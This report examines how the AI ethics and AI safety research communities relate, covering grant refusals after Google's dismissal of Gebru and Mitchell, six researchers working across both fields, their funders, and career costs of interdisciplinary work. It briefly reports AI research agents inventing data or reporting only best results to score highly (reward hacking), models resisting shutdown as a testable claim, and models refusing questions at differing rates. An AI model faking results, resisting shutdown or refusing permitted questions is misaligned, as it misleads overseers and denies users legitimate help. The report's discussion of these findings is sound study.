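However, the two communities still differ over whether the technology is any good. Justen finds more hostility to AI products on Bluesky than among people who think that AI may end the world. In Justen's account, a typical safety advocate generally favours technology and enjoys riding in driverless cars. This is one observer's impression, and it lumps ethics researchers together with a much larger group of people who dislike AI. But the 2023 reply to the pause letter fits this impression, since it objected to exaggerated claims about AI's abilities as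 much as to the neglect of present harms.

Sacks's attacks on safety donors are also a poor basis for an alliance between ethics and safety researchers, because ethics researchers had made some of the same accusations first. In 2023 Raji warned that Open Philanthropy's network could lock in the advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two years later Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking much the same thing. An ethics researcher whose grant the administration had cancelled might still agree with Sacks about the donors.

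Politics since 2025 cannot explain most of the convergence between ethics and safety research, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the two fields' papers growing more alike over a period that began well before Trump's return to office. Politics seems to have made the communities occasional allies against particular bills, which requires much less trust than writing a paper together. An ethics group and a safety group can oppose the same measure without becoming any closer on other subjects, as Bannon and Warren did.

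## Researchers who refused a single label and what it cost them

Some researchers kept working in both ethics and safety while others quarrelled. They are a different group from the better-known academics who turned down Google after it dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, since a researcher can reject a funder and still belong firmly to one community.

### Refusing Google's money

In November 2020 Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario who studies the social effects of AI, applied for a Google research award. According to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, he thought Google was building a strong ethical AI team. By March 2021, when Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies use software that detects emotions, both of the team's leaders had gone. He declined the award in solidarity with them.

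Stark said he could afford to refuse the Google grant because his department had enough money, and that many other people could not. Google told reporters that it had made more than 6,500 of these grants in 15 years and that he was the first person to turn one down. More than 4,300 people outside the company signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Signers gave up much less than someone refusing a grant, but few of them had a grant to refuse, since Google made only about 430 a year on average. Google's count of refusals also leaves out anyone who decided not to apply.

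The table lists the main refusals that people made public.

| Who | What they refused | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Stark | A research award | $60,000 |
| Vijay Chidambaram, who studies data storage at the University of Texas at Austin | Any further Google funding | None on offer, but Google had given him $30,000 in 2018 |
| Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell and Scott Niekum, then at the University of Texas at Austin | An invitation-only online robotics event | None reported |
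| Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP | Google's sponsorship | Not published |

In December 2020, VentureBeat reported that some computer scientists were refusing to review Google's papers. They lost no income, because reviewers are volunteers. But Google published more at AI conferences than any other organisation and depended on reviewers.

The three groups in the table probably gave up the most, because they used sponsorship to support people who are underrepresented in the field. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, which inspired the founding of Queer in AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) said in a joint statement that they could not reconcile Google's actions with their missions. They asked the company to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting. Black in AI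 got its Rockefeller grant the following year, but there is no evidence that it replaced Google's money.

All these people were protesting a company's treatment of its staff, not AI safety research. Their refusals may have slightly widened the gap between the communities, because ethics researchers who gave up company money were left with funders less interested in safety.

### Whether Niekum's protest was a crossing

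Niekum's protest could count as a link between the communities, because he worked on safety himself. He studied how robots can learn from human demonstrations. His lecture slides, *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, list several meanings of "safe", including a self-driving car that provably never crashes as long as some model holds, and an advertising system that, with high probability, always improves. For a fuller classification, he pointed to the 2016 list of safety problems by Amodei and colleagues.

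Niekum's vocabulary changed soon after the protest. In his published CV, the talks up to January 2021 are about "safe" learning, and "value alignment" first appears in a title that July. By February 2023 he was speaking at an alignment workshop at OpenAI. He more likely adopted a word that was spreading through the field than converted to the safety camp. Open Philanthropy's fellows began to use the word much more at about the same time. Niekum's CV lists no grant from a safety donor, and he had already been studying whether a robot had correctly learned what a person wanted.

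Niekum had little to lose by offending Google. He led or shared grants worth about $8.1 million, almost all of it from the National Science Foundation and the US armed forces. The only company grant was $55,000 from Amazon.

In *Scott Niekum*, a Future of Life Institute profile written after he moved to Massachusetts, Niekum names "societal harms" as a concern along with alignment and calls for models that people can audit. But his own research remains technical. On his UMass Amherst page, he describes his laboratory's current goal as AI that is "well-aligned with human objectives" and safe to use. He was therefore a safety researcher who supported two ethics researchers in a dispute with their employer, but he did not work in both fields himself.

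### Four ways to handle the divide

Refusing to join a camp leaves fewer traces than refusing a grant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the tension between ethics and safety:

- In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side.
- In disengagement, they avoid the subject, for instance by telling everyone to focus on the technical work.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a conference or a project but divide it up, so that one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment.
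- In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last. Kasirzadeh has built much of her career on it, so she is not a neutral judge, but she knows the work firsthand.

The six researchers below have records that touch both communities. They are well-documented examples and not a representative sample.

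### Disputing the meaning of "safety"

Deborah Raji started out on the ethics side. Her CV lists work with Google's Ethical AI team, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, followed by several years on FAccT's steering committee. While at AI Now, she and Roel Dobbe wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which compared the 2016 list of safety problems with real accidents.

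In one of these accidents, in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The person behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Safety researchers had a term for this, "absent supervision", meaning that the human overseer is not there to step in. Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber had planned for it by letting managers check on test drivers afterwards, but the managers rarely did. American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Either a better algorithm or a manager checking on the driver might have saved the woman's life.

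Another case was IBM's Watson. A Texas cancer centre had spent $62 million on it over five years, hoping it would recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept patients' records from the developers, so they relied on medical guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved a promising new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. This comes under scalable oversight in the 2016 list, because the developers had to use a substitute for information they could not easily get. Raji and Dobbe add that sometimes it is better not to use machine learning at all.

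They conclude that safety researchers concentrate on what a developer controls, such as a system's reward, and neglect managers, users and bystanders. They also want the people a system affects to have a say in what counts as safe. The three cases show that an ethics researcher could use the safety list and improve on it, though hand-picked cases can't show how often accidents have organisational causes.

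Institutions concerned with safety later sought Raji out. She was a delegate to the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, spoke at a conference on safety frameworks in 2024 and co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. She also advises Canada's AI safety institute. These invitations did not depend on her agreeing with the safety community's priorities, since she had publicly criticised Open Philanthropy's network in Washington. She reports no negative consequences, but the source is her CV, where people are unlikely to mention them.

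Heidy Khlaaf came to AI from an older field, the engineering of systems such as nuclear power plants and drones, where a fault can kill. According to the AI Now Institute, she led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, the company's system for writing code. She then worked on AI at the security firm Trail of Bits, and is now chief AI scientist at AI Now, one of the industry's harshest critics.

Khlaaf does not try to reconcile the communities. In *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf*, a June 2026 podcast from Computer Says Kill, she accused the AI industry of shrinking an established discipline and promoting benchmarks that prove nothing. That September she objected that warnings of extinction are unscientific unless someone can test them. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said, as quoted by the AI Now Institute.

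Her objection is stronger against warnings nobody can test, such as that AI will one day kill everyone, than against those researchers can test, such as that a particular model resists being switched off. Engineers also plan for reactor accidents that have never happened, though they know far more about how a reactor fails than anyone knows about a superintelligence. Khlaaf has credentials in "safety" but rejects much of what the AI safety community believes.

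### Bringing society into alignment

Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained as an engineer and mathematician. She told Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight* that working with Air Canada's data on pilots' schedules helped her see how computer systems shape organisations, and she later turned to philosophy. She has an unusual mix of ethics and safety posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists her as a member of FAccT's steering committee and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is close to the safety community. Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* also lists a part-time job at Google DeepMind.

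Kasirzadeh's research combines the communities' subjects as well as their institutions. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she describes asking language models from several countries about immigration, disability rights and LGBTQ+ rights. Qwen, a Chinese model, refused to answer four times as often as the French model Mistral, and some models gave different opinions depending on the language of the question. A fairness researcher would call this bias, but Kasirzadeh treats it as an alignment problem, because a developer who wants to align a model with "human values" must first decide whose values to use.

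She has also studied AI systems that do scientific research. Some invented data or reported only their best results, which gave them a high score without a real discovery. This is reward hacking, a standard safety problem, but she argues that judging it requires knowing how scientists are supposed to behave.

Kasirzadeh is the only one of the six who mentions a downside. She says interdisciplinary work is harder because "you need to speak other people's language", but she thinks the results are worth the effort and that more conferences now welcome such work. Her funder published the interview, so she had little reason to dwell on rejected papers or failed applications, if there were any.

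Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote about war and self-defence before he turned to AI. MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar* lists him as general chair of FAccT in 2022 and programme co-chair of AIES in 2021. He has since published at FAccT, in philosophy journals and at ICML, a large machine learning conference, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

In 2023 Lazar criticised the safety community's priorities twice within two months. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. It appeared on 30 May, the same day as the one-sentence statement on extinction. In July, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and noted that companies were investing in safety research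 while cutting the teams that dealt with current harms.

A few months later he helped organise a workshop at Stanford that brought together safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes work that would have suited either group:

- Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a set of rules for a model that members of the public had written online. A model trained on them did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on researchers' rules.
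- Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had asked focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States how models should behave.
- Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila institute in Montreal suggested a method from safety engineering that starts by listing the harms to avoid and works back to their causes.

The participants didn't settle their differences. Some doubted that consulting people at the end of training could remove biases a model had picked up earlier, and others noticed that community groups were largely missing from AI safety work. But Shazeda Ahmed, who had studied how the safety community recruits, suggested that fairness researchers could learn from its efforts to build a community, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

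Lazar now calls his subject "sociotechnical AI safety". The name lets him keep his criticisms and still claim a place in the safety field. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either community punished him for it.

### From misspecified goals to neglected people

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT started from the technical side, studying how designers give AI systems the wrong goals and what happens when they do. He explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* that AI systems tend to deliver whatever people can measure. He says he cares about existential safety because he wants technology to support "a rich and diverse set of values", a reason an ethics researcher could also give.

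At the Stanford workshop, he drew on his work with Simon Zhuang to argue that the formal case for worrying about AI safety is also a reason to involve more people in building AI.

In a simple example of the argument, with invented numbers, a company has 100 hours to improve a chatbot. It can spend them on speed, on answers for fluent English speakers or on answers for people still learning English. The benefit of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours help most.

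| | Even split | Best measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on speed | 33.3 | 50 |
| Hours on fluent speakers | 33.3 | 50 |
| Hours on learners | 33.3 | 0 |
| Measured score (speed and fluent speakers only) | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| Total benefit | 17.3 | 14.1 |

The company measures only speed and answers for fluent speakers. To get the best score, it moves every hour away from learners. Its score rises from 11.5 to 14.1, while the total benefit falls from 17.3 to 14.1. Learners lose out even if nobody at the company dislikes them, because they compete for the same hours and the measure leaves them out.

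Safety researchers will recognise the omission of the learners' interests as a misspecified objective, and ethics researchers as neglect of a group. The learners themselves are the most likely to notice it, so the argument supports wider participation. But the argument doesn't show how to weigh their interests against everyone else's, so the two communities would still partly disagree about values.

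Smitha Milli moved from safety into fairness research earlier in their career than most. As a doctoral student at the Berkeley safety centre, Milli presented two papers at the fairness conference in 2019, both written with the centre's Anca Dragan, according to CHAI (2019). One was about people who change their behaviour to satisfy an algorithm, such as by opening a credit card just to improve their credit score. If a lender makes its rules stricter to catch such applicants, honest people must also do more to qualify, and disadvantaged groups can suffer most. Safety researchers have a similar worry about machines that exploit flawed measures.

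Milli then did postdoctoral work at Cornell Tech on how social media spreads divisive posts and how a website could rank comments to include a wider range of views. Open Philanthropy funded this work, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Smitha Milli*. Milli later joined Meta to work on "pluralistic alignment", which Yale FDS's *Smitha Milli* describes as making systems work for people with differing viewpoints. Open Philanthropy, the largest safety donor, thus supported a researcher whose subject was closer to the ethics community's interests than to extinction risk. Milli does not report being pressured to change subject or losing anything by publishing on both sides.

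### Who paid them

The next table lists the outside funders named for five of the six researchers. It omits Khlaaf because the accounts of her career mention employers but not grants.

| Researcher | Funders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raji | Mozilla ($120,000 a year from 2021 to 2025), MacArthur ($500,000) | Raji |
| Kasirzadeh | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences |
| Lazar | Australian Research Council, Templeton World Charity Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google, OpenAI, Insurance Australia Group | MINT Lab |
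| Hadfield-Menell | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences |
| Milli | Open Philanthropy, National Science Foundation | Yale FDS |

Schmidt Sciences funded three of the five. Its fellowship programme, AI2050, asks researchers to choose from a list of hard problems. A philosopher and a computer scientist both won fellowships to work on one of these problems, aligning powerful AI with human interests. This fits the idea that a funder with broad terms can support researchers who work across ethics and safety without asking them to describe themselves differently.

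None of the five researchers lists funding from both a major safety donor and one of the foundations behind AI ethics. Raji's funding came from the ethics foundations, and Milli's private funding came from Open Philanthropy. The lists may be incomplete, and five people is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that individuals could move between ethics and safety while the funding for each stayed separate.

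Lazar's list also shows that turning down a company can make it harder to avoid choosing a camp. Google and OpenAI are among the few funders interested in both communities' subjects. A researcher who followed Stark's example would have to do without them, which would be harder for a boundary researcher who needs their money or models than for a sociologist in a well-funded department.

### What mixed careers cost in other fields

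Six people saying little about the disadvantages of refusing a single label is weak evidence that there were none. Larger studies of interdisciplinary researchers do find disadvantages, though they don't cover AI ethics and safety.

In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's main grant scheme over five years, including those that failed. Such records are missing for AI funders. They measured how evenly each proposal's work was spread across fields and how far apart those fields were. A project that is half chemistry and half history would score much higher than one that is nearly all chemistry with a little physics.

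The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded. This remained true after controlling for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. The records can't show whether the interdisciplinary proposals were worse or reviewers undervalued them.

The result applies better to some boundary researchers than to others. Lazar and Kasirzadeh combine philosophy with computer science, which are far apart on such a scale. A project on both fairness and alignment could sit entirely within computer science and would hardly count as interdisciplinary, so Milli and Hadfield-Menell might have escaped this penalty. Reviewers could still have marked down their proposals because of the quarrel between the communities, but Bromham and colleagues did not set out to measure such hostility.

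*Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2017) covers almost 900 scientists already working at American research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. Leahey and colleagues suggest that learning another field and working with people trained differently take time, and that reviewers may add delays.

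This pattern would hurt young researchers most. A hiring committee can count papers straight away, but citations take years to build up. Someone who leaves after four years may have done all the work of learning two fields and received almost none of the recognition. A professor with a secure post, as Lazar was when he moved into AI, can wait for the citations to build up.

Raji is an exception because she became well known before she began her doctorate. Her 2019 audit of face-analysis products with Joy Buolamwini won a best-paper award at AIES, and she had several fellowships before she enrolled at Berkeley. But that success came from ethics research. By the time she advised safety institutes, she already had a reputation and foundation money to fall back on.

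### Researchers missing from the record

The researchers who suffered most for working between ethics and safety are probably the hardest to find. They may have left the field without writing about it, and publications rarely profile researchers who leave.

Looking only at the researchers who stayed can be misleading. Suppose that 100 young researchers work in both fields and that 30 of them suffer serious career harm, such as years without a grant. If 25 of those 30 leave, only five of the remaining 75 have been harmed. Someone who picked six of the 75 at random would miss all five about 65% of the time. The six researchers above could therefore look as they do even if working in both fields had badly harmed nearly a third of those who tried it.

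The actual selection is stronger because these six researchers are far from a random sample. They hold posts at leading institutions, and most of the evidence about them comes from their own CVs and from documents by their employers and funders, all written to describe achievements.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect hostility to drive people away. They argue that newcomers who meet personal attacks instead of clear disagreements become confused and alienated, and that open conflict leaves less room for mixed or uncertain positions. Driving people away would count as exit in the sense used here, but they studied papers rather than careers, so they have no count of how many people left. Leahey and colleagues' sample also leaves out people who quit research early, because it includes only scientists who stayed long enough to work at a centre.

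Roytburg and Miller's data could help if someone restored the authors with only one paper to the network, since they would include any student who wrote one paper on both subjects and then gave up. A better study would start with everyone whose first paper on ethics, safety or both appeared in, say, 2020, and check who was still publishing five years later. If mixed authors had disappeared much more often than specialists from similar universities, leaving would look like an important part of the sorting. The researchers would then need to interview some of those who left, because a person who stops publishing may have found a job she likes better.

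Survivorship bias can also hide how much the visible researchers gained. A government organising a safety summit may want someone who can speak for people AI already harms, and a conference meant to include both communities needs organisers both will trust. Kasirzadeh was programme co-chair of the IASEAI conference in 2025 and 2026. When few people can fill such roles, those few get many invitations. A student who copied their careers could not count on the same reward, because each additional researcher working across both communities would make the others less scarce.
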